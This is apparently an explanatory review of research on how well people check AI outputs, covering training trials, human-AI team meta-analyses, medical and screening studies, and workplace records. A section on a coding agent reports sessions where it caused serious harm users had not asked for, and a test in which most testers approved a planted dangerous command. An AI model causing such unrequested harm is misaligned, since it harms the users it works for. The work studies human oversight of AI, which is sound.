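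With only 36 students, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit, and Puppart and Aru cite earlier studies with better results. Morrill and Noetel found that a five-minute text reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. Chiang and Yin found that a short warning that a model performs worse on unfamiliar data reduced over-reliance on it. Their result may have been better because the warning explained when to doubt the model, which is more useful than a general statement that it makes mistakes, but the tasks and AI systems also differed.

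Learning about AI can also make people rely on it more. *Beneficial Mistrust in Generative AI* describes an experiment by Pinski and colleagues in which people who read instructions about AI handed 14.1 percentage points more of their decisions over to it. The extra trust was sensible there because the AI generally improved their results, but the same readers might have done badly with a worse system.

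A lecture leaves similar gaps. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) gave 185 second-year medical students an introductory lecture on AI's capabilities and limitations, followed by a practice case. The students ranked the possible diagnoses, consulted an AI chatbot, and ranked them again. Accuracy improved for 65 students and worsened for 26. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than the other students did, so they could apparently tell that it had changed their minds, but not whether it had helped. Since every student attended the lecture, nobody knows how many would have done worse without it. Hayden and colleagues recommend combining such coursework with practice cases and teacher-led discussion.

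### Practice with a tool that fails

Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, tested a more demanding kind of training well before chatbots existed. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) compared warning people about failures with letting them experience failures directly. Twenty-four engineering students ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and suggested a repair. The students could check its work by opening gauges and graphs.

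All the students first learned to find faults by hand, and the researchers warned them that the aid could fail. For half of the students, the aid also missed two of the ten faults during training.

In the test, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then failed to report the tenth. Of the students who had received only the warning, 80% overlooked that fault, compared with 18% of those who had experienced misses in training. When the aid missed another fault later, the two groups did about equally well (22% and 18% overlooked it). The warned students had apparently learned from their first real failure what the others had learned in training, but in a hospital that failure could have harmed a patient.

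The training helped only with the kind of failure that students had practised. For the last fault in the test, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper in which participants who experienced wrong diagnoses in training later checked diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not look harder for faults when the aid reported none. A radiologist who has practised with false flags from the head-scan software may likewise be no better at finding a bleed that it missed. Training should therefore include both kinds of error.

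*Misuse of automation*, by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, reports a larger experiment with the same kind of simulator, involving 88 engineering students. All had passed a test of finding faults without the aid, so they had the skill to catch its mistakes. At the end of the session, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis. It misled 9 of the 44 students for whom it had always been right (20.4%), but only 2 of the 44 who had met a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session (4.5%). In the longer sessions, students who had met an early failure also opened 97% of the gauges they needed, compared with 92% for the others, and did not take significantly longer to decide.

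Of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, five had opened every gauge they needed to see that it was wrong. Four of those five seem to have looked at the readings without properly processing them. An employer who monitors reviewers by logging which screens they open would have recorded a thorough check in each case.

These results are more encouraging than the conclusion in Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". The results are compatible with that conclusion if "prevented" means eliminated, since some students who had experienced failures still made the error. The experiments also don't show how long the benefit lasts. Reichenbach and colleagues' students experienced the early failure at most about two hours before the test, whereas a reviewer might go months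 between a course and the next serious error.

### When practice makes people worse

Practice with errors can also backfire. *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) asked 234 people online to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Participants gave an answer, saw the answer of an AI that was right 80% of the time, and then made a final decision. Between two sets of ten reviews, about three-quarters of them did eight practice tasks, in which they looked for faults in the AI's answers and explanations and learned after each task whether the AI had been right.

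After the practice, participants' accuracy fell from 67% to 63%. When their first answer was wrong and the AI's was right, they switched to the AI's answer 30% of the time, down from 38%. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer 61% of the time, down from 64%. They had become more reluctant to accept good advice without getting better at resisting bad advice. The fall in accuracy was statistically significant, but the evidence for the other changes is weaker.

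One likely reason for the drop is that the AI was wrong on half of the practice tasks but only a fifth of the real ones. The drop was most noticeable among participants who saw the AI's mistakes before its successes, although He and colleagues found no significant difference between the orders. In the spacecraft simulator, by contrast, the aid failed about as often in training as in the test.

Another reason may be how easily people can check the AI's answers, which also affects whether explanations help. An engineering student who doubted a diagnosis could open a gauge to find out whether it was right, but a person who doubts the AI's opinion of a hotel review can only reread the review.

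A workshop for French schoolchildren combined explanation with practice and had better results. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) studied 116 pupils aged about 13 to 15, 76 of whom attended a two-hour session. These pupils learned how language models produce text and why fluent answers can be wrong. In small groups, they then predicted whether a prompt would get a good answer, tried it, evaluated the result and revised the prompt if necessary.

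Two days later, all 116 pupils solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of the prompts left out important information. Pupils who had attended the workshop accepted 51.5% of these weak prompts, while the others accepted 66.7%. When they accepted one, workshop pupils asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the others. They were also better at judging whether the chatbot's answers were correct. Their final scores were only slightly higher, at 11.4 out of 20 compared with 10.3.

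Clerc and colleagues assigned whole classes according to the timetable, so the groups may already have differed in science ability. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test. The main measure was whether pupils noticed a poor question, which is a different skill from noticing a wrong answer. Even so, the trial shows that a two-hour workshop can change how people use an AI system, at least for two days.

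### Suspicion and discrimination

These trials show why a fall in the number of AI answers that people accept is a poor measure of training. Training may increase suspicion (a general readiness to object) without improving discrimination (telling wrong outputs from right ones). The table compares how often people rejected bad and good AI outputs or, in the workshop, bad and good prompts.

| Study | Training | Rejected bad ones, without → with training | Rejected good ones, without → with training |
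|---|---|---|---|
| Puppart and Aru | Four-minute text | 44% → 51% | 19% → 37% |
| He and colleagues | Practice on AI errors | 64% → 61% | 62% → 70% |
| Clerc and colleagues | Two-hour workshop | 33% → 49% | 21% → 26% |

The figures for He and colleagues compare the same people before and after training, and cover only cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed. In this experiment and Puppart and Aru's, the larger change was in how often people rejected good advice. In the workshop, the larger change was in how often they rejected weak prompts, which is the pattern an employer should want.

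Signal detection theory measures discrimination with a quantity called sensitivity. To calculate it, researchers convert each rejection rate to a z-score, its position on a standard bell curve, and subtract one from the other:

sensitivity = *z*(share of bad outputs rejected) − *z*(share of good outputs rejected)

Somebody who rejects good and bad outputs equally often has a sensitivity of zero, however suspicious they are. The group averages in Puppart and Aru's experiment give a sensitivity of about 0.73 for students who read the short introduction and 0.37 for those who read the longer text. This rough calculation from a small sample suggests that the longer text made students more suspicious and, if anything, less able to tell good outputs from bad. In the workshop study, Clerc and colleagues measured a sensitivity of 0.53 for pupils who attended and 0.28 for those who did not. That gain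 was not statistically significant, so even here the evidence of better discrimination is incomplete. The researchers suggest that the workshop mainly made pupils act on doubts they would have had anyway.

An employer who tests staff at the end of a course should mix wrong outputs with right ones to measure how well staff can tell them apart. If every item contained an error, a person who rejected everything would get full marks.

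### Feedback and pay

Feedback could help people tell correct AI advice from incorrect advice because it shows them which of their decisions were wrong. *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds* (Dolan, 2026) describes experiments by Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave at the Wharton School. They gave people logic puzzles with a tempting wrong answer and let them consult a chatbot set up to be right on some puzzles and confidently wrong on others. In the first experiment, people who opened the chatbot followed its wrong advice about 80% of the time.

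In a later experiment with 450 people, half could earn a 20-cent bonus and learned immediately whether each answer was right. This group rejected faulty advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% for the other participants. The improvement is one of the largest in these trials, but the group still accepted more than half of the bad advice. The rejection rate for correct advice is also needed to tell whether participants got better at spotting bad advice or became more suspicious of all advice.

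The same participants received both the money and the feedback, so the experiment cannot show which of them helped. Other results suggest that money alone does little. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports on an experiment with an AI model that usually gave wrong answers. Paying participants raised their accuracy from 9% to 16%, still below the 27% achieved by people without AI. He and colleagues paid a small bonus for every correct decision, but their participants still did worse after training.

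Participants also received feedback during the puzzles, so it is unknown whether they would have kept rejecting bad advice once the feedback stopped. At work, feedback often arrives late or not at all. A radiologist may hear about a missed bleed only if the patient comes back, and a recruiter never sees how a rejected applicant would have done the job. Reviewers learn least about cases that nobody rechecks, which include most of the outputs they accept. Employers could provide immediate feedback by planting test cases, as airport security does.

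### Accuracy cues for trained physicians

Another approach is to tell reviewers, case by case, how much to trust the AI. Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (June 2026). They asked 72 physicians with AI training to diagnose six written cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors.

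All the physicians in the trial could consult the recommendations, and markers who did not know which group each physician was in scored the answers. One group also saw two cues. The first was ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, to give them a realistic expectation. The second was a numerical rating and a coloured light beside each recommendation, which the researchers derived from the average of three AI models from different families.

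According to the trial's registry entry, as reproduced by Syfrah (2026), a red light meant that the models' average confidence was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, so the physician should look carefully. Orange meant that confidence was at or above that level but below 100%. Green meant that the models fully agreed, though it also came with a caution.

Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who did not (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the true benefit could be very small or quite large. All participants had at least ten hours of training, including practice in writing prompts and evaluating content, so the result shows that the cues added something to training but not how they would work without it. The score combines cases with right and wrong advice, and the physicians saw both cues together, so it is unclear from the overall gain which cue helped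 or whether physicians caught more errors.

The cues are more useful than a general warning in one respect, which is that they show physicians which cases to doubt. But they depend on other AI models. The researchers inserted the errors in this trial, so there was no particular reason for the other models to make the same ones. In ordinary use, several models may make the same mistake because they learned from similar data, and the physician would then see a green light beside a wrong diagnosis. A physician who has learned to rely on the lights might check that case less carefully than one who never had them. Testing the cues on mistakes the model makes on its own would show how serious this problem is.

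### Knowledge of AI and confidence

People who know more about AI may also be worse at judging their own work with it. A team led by Aalto University in Finland asked 246 people to solve 20 problems from the American law school admission test with AI. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* reports that participants scored three points higher than a comparison population but overestimated their scores by four points. Those with higher AI literacy were more confident and judged their performance less accurately. A second study with 452 people had the same results.

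The researchers did not train anyone, so the finding is a correlation. People who are already confident may be more interested in learning about AI, or may rate their knowledge more highly. Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, suggests that AI literacy may be too technical to help people work well with these systems. Most participants sent the AI only one prompt per problem, which gave them little chance to notice a mistake.

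What staff say they learned may be a poor measure of a course, though asking them is the easiest way for employers to evaluate it. Clerc and colleagues found practically no relationship between pupils' answers to a questionnaire about AI and their scores on the science problems. In Puppart and Aru's experiment, students who read the longer text were more likely to say they had learned how to use ChatGPT wisely, but they then rejected its right answers almost twice as often as the other students.

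## Comparisons of people working with AI and AI working alone

Trials of training compare reviewers with one another, or compare the same reviewers before and after a course. They rarely show how well the AI system would have done without review, which an employer needs to know before relying on a reviewer as a safeguard.

### Better than the person, or better than the AI

A hospital where radiologists already read every head scan will want to know whether the software improves their readings, while a hospital whose software could send out results by itself will want to know whether having a radiologist check those results improves them. A radiologist working with the software may do better than the radiologist alone but worse than the software alone, because a strong system can improve a weaker reader's results without bringing them up to its own level.

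*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues that produced both a failure and a success. Participants looked for fake hotel reviews or classified bird images, using the same kind of screen and an AI that was 73% accurate on each task.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI | Rough ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
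| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | 88% |
| Bird images | 81% | 73% | 90% | 95% |

The ceiling is the score people would get if they always chose correctly between their own answer and the AI's, assuming that the two make unrelated mistakes. In both tasks, it was about 14 or 15 percentage points above the score of the better partner working alone. People classifying birds with the AI scored nine points above the better partner. People judging hotel reviews scored four points below it, even though the AI had raised their own accuracy by 14 points. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI.

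When a reviewer serves as a safeguard, the person and AI together should be compared with the AI alone, as in the error formula. Comparing them with the person alone is fair where the AI can't act by itself, for instance because the law requires a doctor to make the decision.

### Averages over hundreds of experiments

Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together, which gave 370 comparisons. The researchers used Hedges' *g* to put different tasks on one scale. This is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores (a measure of their spread), with a correction for small samples.

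People with AI scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people alone. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would outperform about 74% of people without it. But people with AI scored 0.23 standard deviations lower than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. The table breaks down this second result.

| Experiments | Pair compared with the better partner (*g*) | 95% confidence interval |
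|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| People stronger than the AI | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| AI stronger than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Choosing between set options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating content | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

The overall average sets a higher bar than a safeguard has to meet, because a reviewer only needs to improve on the AI's work, not on their own unaided work. The third row is more worrying for employers, because it shows that adding a person made the results worse on average where the AI was stronger. In more than 95% of the arrangements, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, which is close to what a reviewer does.

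Most review also consists of choosing between set options, such as approving or rejecting, which is the type of task where the losses occurred. The gain for creating content comes from only 34 comparisons and could be due to chance, although the difference between the two types of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues think that writing or drawing includes routine parts that the AI can fill in, whereas in most of the decision tasks the person and the AI each did the whole task.

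Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to search for studies and extract the numbers. The agents included 420 papers, nearly all of them new. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.35. Leaving out unusual experiments reduced the shortfall to 0.20. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage, so the agents may have made undetected errors. Still, two largely separate sets of studies show the same pattern.

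Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons in the 2026 analysis included the AI working alone. The other 91% could show that AI helps people, but not that a reviewer made the AI's results worse.

Medical studies have found similar results. In 2025, Liu and colleagues reviewed 52 studies of clinicians working with AI and found that the teams did no better than AI alone, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026). *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* reports that, in the same review, AI generally improved clinicians' performance, and clinicians did better when they weighed the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when the work passed from one to the other in sequence. The last finding is not encouraging for cognitive forcing, which also puts the two judgments in sequence.

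In an August 2026 essay in the medical journal *JAMA*, Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argued from this research that once AI alone is consistently better than physicians alone, physicians who correct its errors are likely to make care worse. One of the co-authors runs a health AI company, and another has invested in that company and in OpenAI.

Their conclusion fits the average results, but results varied enormously between experiments, so we can't use an average to determine what will happen in a particular clinic. Vaccaro and colleagues also point out that most of the scores counted every error equally, so they could miss the value of a person who prevents a few very serious ones.

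### Physicians against GPT-4 and MAI-DxO

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a physician trial from late 2023 by Goh and colleagues, made this problem widely known in medicine. Access to GPT-4 barely raised the physicians' scores (76%, compared with 74% without it), while GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%.

The comparison somewhat favored the model, because the researchers refined its prompt over several attempts while the physicians wrote their own. Goh and colleagues suggest that training in prompting might help. However, *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* (Barone, Selvaggi and colleagues, 2026) describes an analysis of physicians' chat logs in which no way of presenting a case to the model, from pasting in all of it to typing short searches, was associated with higher scores. Physicians may also have held on to their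 first impressions and dismissed correct suggestions. Sánchez points out that the trial tested none of these explanations.

Goh and colleagues warned that the result does not justify letting the model diagnose patients unsupervised. Clinicians had already examined the patients, picked out the relevant facts and written them up, and the model's score depended on that work.

Physicians did benefit from GPT-4 in another trial that Barone and colleagues describe, in which 92 physicians decided how to manage five written cases. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those without it, but took about two minutes longer per case. The different task or the different scoring may explain the better result.

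GPT-4 is now several generations old, and newer systems can gather some of the information themselves. In October 2026, Microsoft published results for MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system that asks for more information about a case, orders tests and revises its diagnosis as results arrive. It worked through simulations of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and of a set of more typical emergency cases. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives the following scores.

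| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult | 83% | 36% with reference materials, 22% without |
| Emergency | 80% | 47% |

The physicians in this comparison diagnosed the cases themselves and did not check MAI-DxO's answers, so the results do not test human review. The physicians also worked individually, whereas a hospital would often refer such difficult cases to a specialist or a team.

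The error formula gives a rough idea of how careful a reviewer would have to be. Suppose physicians with reference materials correctly diagnosed 36% of the difficult cases that MAI-DxO got wrong, the same share as they managed overall. They would lower its error rate only if they changed fewer than about 7% of its correct diagnoses to wrong ones. They would probably solve fewer than 36%, since cases the system gets wrong are likely to be hard for people too, and the 7% limit would then be even lower.

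Microsoft plans a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where researchers will compare the system's assessments with physicians' independent ones. The study should show whether the system still outperforms physicians outside a simulation, but as described, it won't measure what physicians add by reviewing the system's assessments.

### Sharing the work in Swedish breast screening

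People working with AI have done well in a much larger trial with real patients. In January 2026, Gommers and colleagues published the full results of a Swedish trial of breast screening in *The Lancet*. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to the usual procedure, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to one in which AI helped to divide the work:

1. The software examined each mammogram and gave it a risk score from 1 to 10.
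2. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two radiologists read those that scored 10.
3. The radiologists could see the score and the software's marks on suspicious areas, and they decided whether to call the woman back for more tests.

Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it, and their false-positive rate was no higher. Cancers found between screenings were 12% less common, although chance could explain that difference. In interim results, the reading workload also fell by 44%, because most mammograms needed only one radiologist.

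One radiologist read every mammogram, and a second radiologist also read those that the software scored as high risk. This directs the most human attention to the mammograms most likely to show cancer, and it differs from asking a person to approve or reject a series of finished answers. Some risk remains for women with low scores, because only one radiologist could catch a cancer that the software had underrated.

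The trial is strong evidence that radiologists do better with AI in this arrangement than without it. But no group of women had their mammograms read by software alone, so the trial cannot show how much the radiologists contributed to the result. A health service could use the trial to justify adopting the software, but not to prove that radiologists make the software safer.

### Students who beat the model

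*Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller trial that compared students alone, ChatGPT-4o alone, and the two together. Students working with ChatGPT-4o did best. The trial gave 68 German medical students three written cases of rheumatic disease. Half could use websites and books. The other half first answered with the same resources, then put the case to ChatGPT-4o and answered again.

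Students with ChatGPT named the right disease 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for students without it and 71.6% for ChatGPT's own first choice. The results look less favorable when split by case. Roemer and colleagues report the second case separately, and subtracting it from the totals gives the figures for the other two.

| Cases | Students without ChatGPT | ChatGPT alone | Students with ChatGPT |
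|---|---|---|---|
| Second case | 55.9% | 17.6% | 52.9% |
| First and third cases | 20.6% | 98.5% | 89.7% |
| All three | 32.4% | 71.6% | 77.5% |

Students working with ChatGPT did better overall than either did alone, but in neither of the first two rows did they beat the better of the two. The patient in the second case was a 20-year-old woman with rheumatoid arthritis, but ChatGPT usually suggested juvenile idiopathic arthritis, a disease that begins in childhood. The share of students in the ChatGPT group with the right answer fell from 73.5% before they consulted it to 52.9% afterwards. On the other two cases, ChatGPT was almost always right, but students changed some of its correct answers to wrong ones.

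When reviewing ChatGPT's answers, the students corrected 14 of the 29 wrong ones and changed 8 of the 73 right ones to wrong ones. The net gain was six correct answers out of 102, small enough to be due to chance. Students with ChatGPT also spent longer on each case than those without it (about eight and a half minutes compared with five).

About 90% of the answers would have been right if the students had kept their own first answers in the second case and used ChatGPT's in the other two. Choosing that split in advance would have required knowing where ChatGPT was weak. A few students noticed the weakness while working. Two of them asked ChatGPT about the age limit for juvenile arthritis, realised that its suggested diagnosis did not fit, and kept their own correct one.

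### When a pair does better than its stronger member

The rheumatology trial shows why people and AI working together need to make different errors. The students could get the second case right only because they knew something that ChatGPT kept getting wrong. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes the same effect on a larger scale. Groups of several people and several AI models diagnosed written cases most reliably, because people and AI made systematically different errors. Deciding as a group is a safer way to use those differences than relying on a single reviewer, who can overrule a correct answer alone.

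This advantage can disappear as the AI improves. For a time, chess players using computers were stronger than computers alone, but by 2017 computers alone had overtaken even the best human-computer teams, according to Medical Economics. An employer that has measured the benefit of a reviewer should therefore measure it again after each major update to the system.

Experiments tend to remove a reviewer's other advantage, context that the AI lacks. Goh and colleagues, for example, gave the physicians and GPT-4 the same text. Such studies may therefore underestimate a reviewer's value, at least where the reviewer has time to look for information that the AI doesn't have.

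The simulated primary care consultations described earlier were more realistic in this respect, because the AI only listened to the conversation and its suggestions depended on what the physician asked. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports that physicians listed the right diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with the AI and 62.3% without it. The AI could not have run a consultation by itself, so there was no AI-alone score to compare with these results. The gain may be larger than it would be in a clinic, because the physicians without AI had no reference materials.

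Making different errors from the AI and having extra information do little to help reviewers who cannot tell which answer to trust, as with the hotel reviews. Most participants in the heart-sound study never noticed that the AI had begun to fail, so someone may need to tell reviewers when this happens.

*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, a reanalysis of the 74 papers behind the 2024 averages, found that most of the experiments did little to help participants learn, such as telling them whether their decisions had been right. Pairs did somewhat better in the experiments that gave this feedback. When participants saw explanations of the AI's answers, the pair outperformed the better partner working alone if participants also received feedback, and did worse than that partner if they did not. However, the experiments differed in many other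 ways, so only a trial that varies the feedback itself could confirm that it improves results.

If feedback is slow, an employer can instead decide in advance which parts of the work go to people and which to AI. Only three of the experiments from 2020 to 2023 divided a task this way, and the small gain they found could be due to chance. In the 2026 analysis, dividing the work was associated with better results than both baselines. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a reason for further experiments, not as proof. The Swedish trial tested one such division on a large scale, but compared it only with radiologists working without AI.

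### Why people prefer an algorithm they can adjust

An organisation may want a human in the loop even if that person does not improve accuracy, because staff are more willing to use a system they can correct. Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova tested this with 292 students at ETH Zurich and summarise the results in *Putting a Human in the Loop* on Oxford Law Blogs.

The students predicted how well other people had done in a maths test, based on short personal profiles. They could get an estimate from a statistical model or from people. The researchers had chosen estimates that were almost identical, and told the students that both sources were equally accurate. When the students had to accept the estimate unchanged, 66% preferred the model. When they could adjust it, the share rose by seven percentage points, and they were more confident in their predictions.

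The reviewers' adjustments made the predictions less accurate. The reviewers were also less likely to adjust an estimate that was far off than one that was nearly right, and when they did adjust a bad estimate, they tended to change it by less. A reviewer is most valuable when the system makes a large mistake, but these reviewers did least in those cases. They were students with no special knowledge of the task and only a short profile to work from, so qualified staff with more information might do better.

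Whether getting more people to use the model is worth the lost accuracy depends on what they would do otherwise. In this experiment, the alternative was an equally good estimate from people, so persuading more students to choose the model gained nothing. At work, the alternative may be an employee's unaided guess. If the model is much better, letting staff adjust its estimates could improve decisions overall, even if most of their adjustments are mistakes.

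## Records and surveys of human review at work

Many employers log how often their staff accept or reject an AI system's proposals. These logs cover real decisions, often far more than any experiment does, but they are easy to misread because they seldom record which outputs were wrong.

### What an approval rate can show

If reviewers approve 97% of an AI system's requests, they may be careless, or nearly all the requests may be safe. The table shows three ways reviewers could reject 30 out of 1,000 requests.

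| Situation | Harmful requests | Harmful ones rejected | Harmless ones rejected | Harmful ones approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful reviewers | 30 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Mostly safe system | 5 | 1 | 29 | 4 |
| Careless reviewers | 200 | 30 | 0 | 170 |

In the notation of the error formula, the share of requests rejected is *ed* + (1 − *e*)*f*. An employer can get this share from a log, but not the system's error rate (*e*), the share of errors caught (*d*) or the share of good outputs rejected (*f*). To learn how many errors got through, the employer needs another source, such as an audit of approved requests.

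The approval rate limits how many harmful requests reviewers can have stopped. Reviewers who rejected 30 of 1,000 requests stopped at most 30 harmful ones. If an audit finds that 100 of the 1,000 were harmful, the reviewers approved at least 70 of those.

### Permission requests from a coding agent

Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, has published records from Claude Code, an agent that writes software and runs commands on the user's computer. By default, the agent originally asked permission before each action, which made the user a human in the loop.

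Users give an AI agent more freedom as they get used to it. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

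Anthropic thinks that experienced users stop approving each step and watch for trouble instead, which would move them from in the loop to on the loop. This is plausible, but a user who no longer gets permission requests can stop the agent only by interrupting it, so interruptions might rise even if users paid no more attention. Many interruptions also had little to do with safety. In a sample that Claude classified, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes the increase in interruptions as small. People who distrusted the agent may also have stopped using it long before their 750th session.

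Anthropic found that agents built by other companies on its models had less human involvement in harder work. People were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex ones. Anthropic cannot see review that happens elsewhere in a customer's systems, so the true figures may be higher.

In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the agent's plans. Anthropic accepts that most of the requests are probably routine. A plan covers a whole piece of work, so users have more reason to read it, and they may reject it only because they want something different. The difference between the two rates suggests that people use their judgment when a decision seems worth the effort, but it does not show that they catch more errors in plans.

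The 97% also leaves out requests that users chose not to receive. By June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing certain commands to run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission requests switched off.

### A test of approval fatigue

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to measure how many dangerous requests people would approve. The testers did coding tasks in a test environment, knowing that someone was evaluating them but not what for. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced one of the ordinary requests. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving the command did no damage.

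143 testers (13.6%) stopped the command. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests. This decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but fatigue cannot be the whole problem, since about five out of six testers approved the command even early on. Unless the timing of the command was random, part of the decline may also have occurred because the testers who had already answered 50 requests were people who clicked quickly from the start.

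An automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). The testers stopped 137 of those 937 (15%) but only 6 of the 116 that the check let through (5%), so using both would have raised the total only from 937 to 943. The commands that the check missed were apparently also harder for people to recognise, as happens when two human reviewers share a blind spot.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results. It published them when it announced that the automated check would replace individual approval as the default on several of its plans. It also says business customers using the check produce about 25% more code changes. It reports how many dangerous commands the check blocked in the test, but not how many harmless ones it blocked. The testers had no project of their own to protect, so they may have been less careful than developers at work.

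Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. This evidence is weaker, because users chose their own settings and may have been doing different work under each, and an AI model graded the harm. Even so, the test provides measurements that Brandwine's argument against repeated approval lacked. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

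### Child-welfare workers and a faulty score

Ordinary records can show how well reviewers catch errors if somebody later discovers which outputs were wrong. This happened in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where hotline workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016, the county gave them software that scores each report from 1 to 20 according to the risk to the children. It labels the most serious reports "mandatory", and workers need a supervisor's approval to leave one uninvestigated. The county later discovered that a technical fault had put wrong data into the calculation, making some scores too high and others too low.

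*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used records of 11,802 reports to compare the scores workers saw with the scores they should have seen. Workers investigated 66% of all reports labelled for mandatory investigation. When the label was a mistake, they investigated 57% and rejected the label for the other 43%, even though each rejection needed a supervisor's approval.

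Workers did better when the score was too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated nearly 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. These choices appear to have been good ones, because social workers who visited the families opened a case for more than half of the first group and 15% of the second. Workers were about as likely to investigate a report that should have had the mandatory label whatever score they saw, even when the displayed risk was more than 12 points too low.

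The hotline workers had several advantages over participants in a typical experiment. They heard the caller's account and could look up the family's records, which often contained the correct data where the software had errors. They had also learned to make these decisions before the software arrived, so workers hired later might not do as well. De-Arteaga and colleagues cannot tell which advantage mattered most, because they studied past decisions and could not vary the conditions.

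An "error" in this study is a score that differed from the one the software should have calculated. Workers could find such an error by checking the records. A bias in the records themselves would be much harder to notice, because it would affect both the software and the information workers used to check it.

### Officials who rarely disagree

Spanish police use software called VioGén to estimate whether a woman who has reported violence by a partner or former partner is likely to suffer it again. An officer interviews her, looks at other evidence and answers 35 questions. The software then gives a risk level from negligible to extreme, which helps determine whether she gets regular patrols or mainly follow-up calls.

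Officers learn to overrule the software when the evidence calls for it, but they accept its result about 95% of the time, according to The New York Times' *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024). Eticas (2024), which audited the system from outside, cites 2014 research for the same figure.

About 8% of the women whom VioGén rated at negligible risk and 14% of those it rated at low risk later reported further harm. The newspaper also found the risk levels of 98 women who were later killed by their partners or former partners. VioGén had rated 55 of them at negligible or low risk. Spain's interior ministry objects that some of these killings happened more than a year after the first assessment, and that others were committed by a different partner. It also says that repeat attacks have fallen from 40% to about 15% of cases since 2007.

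These figures do not prove that officers accepted scores carelessly, because some women rated low risk may die even if the ratings are accurate. The software seems to distinguish more dangerous cases from less dangerous ones, since 83% of the women in active cases were in the lower risk categories, compared with 56% of the 98 who died. Judging the officers' review would require knowing whether the 5% of results they changed were the ones that needed changing, and the government has not published comprehensive data on how well the system works.

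Heavy caseloads make effective review difficult. In some places, one officer is responsible for more than 100 women. The officer and the software also depend on the same interview, so a woman who is too frightened to tell the police everything may mislead both. One woman in southern Spain repeatedly got a low score because she was afraid and ashamed to give full answers. A check of the result had not corrected the score, but after a specialist lawyer helped her with the answers, it rose to extreme and she received round-the-clock protection.

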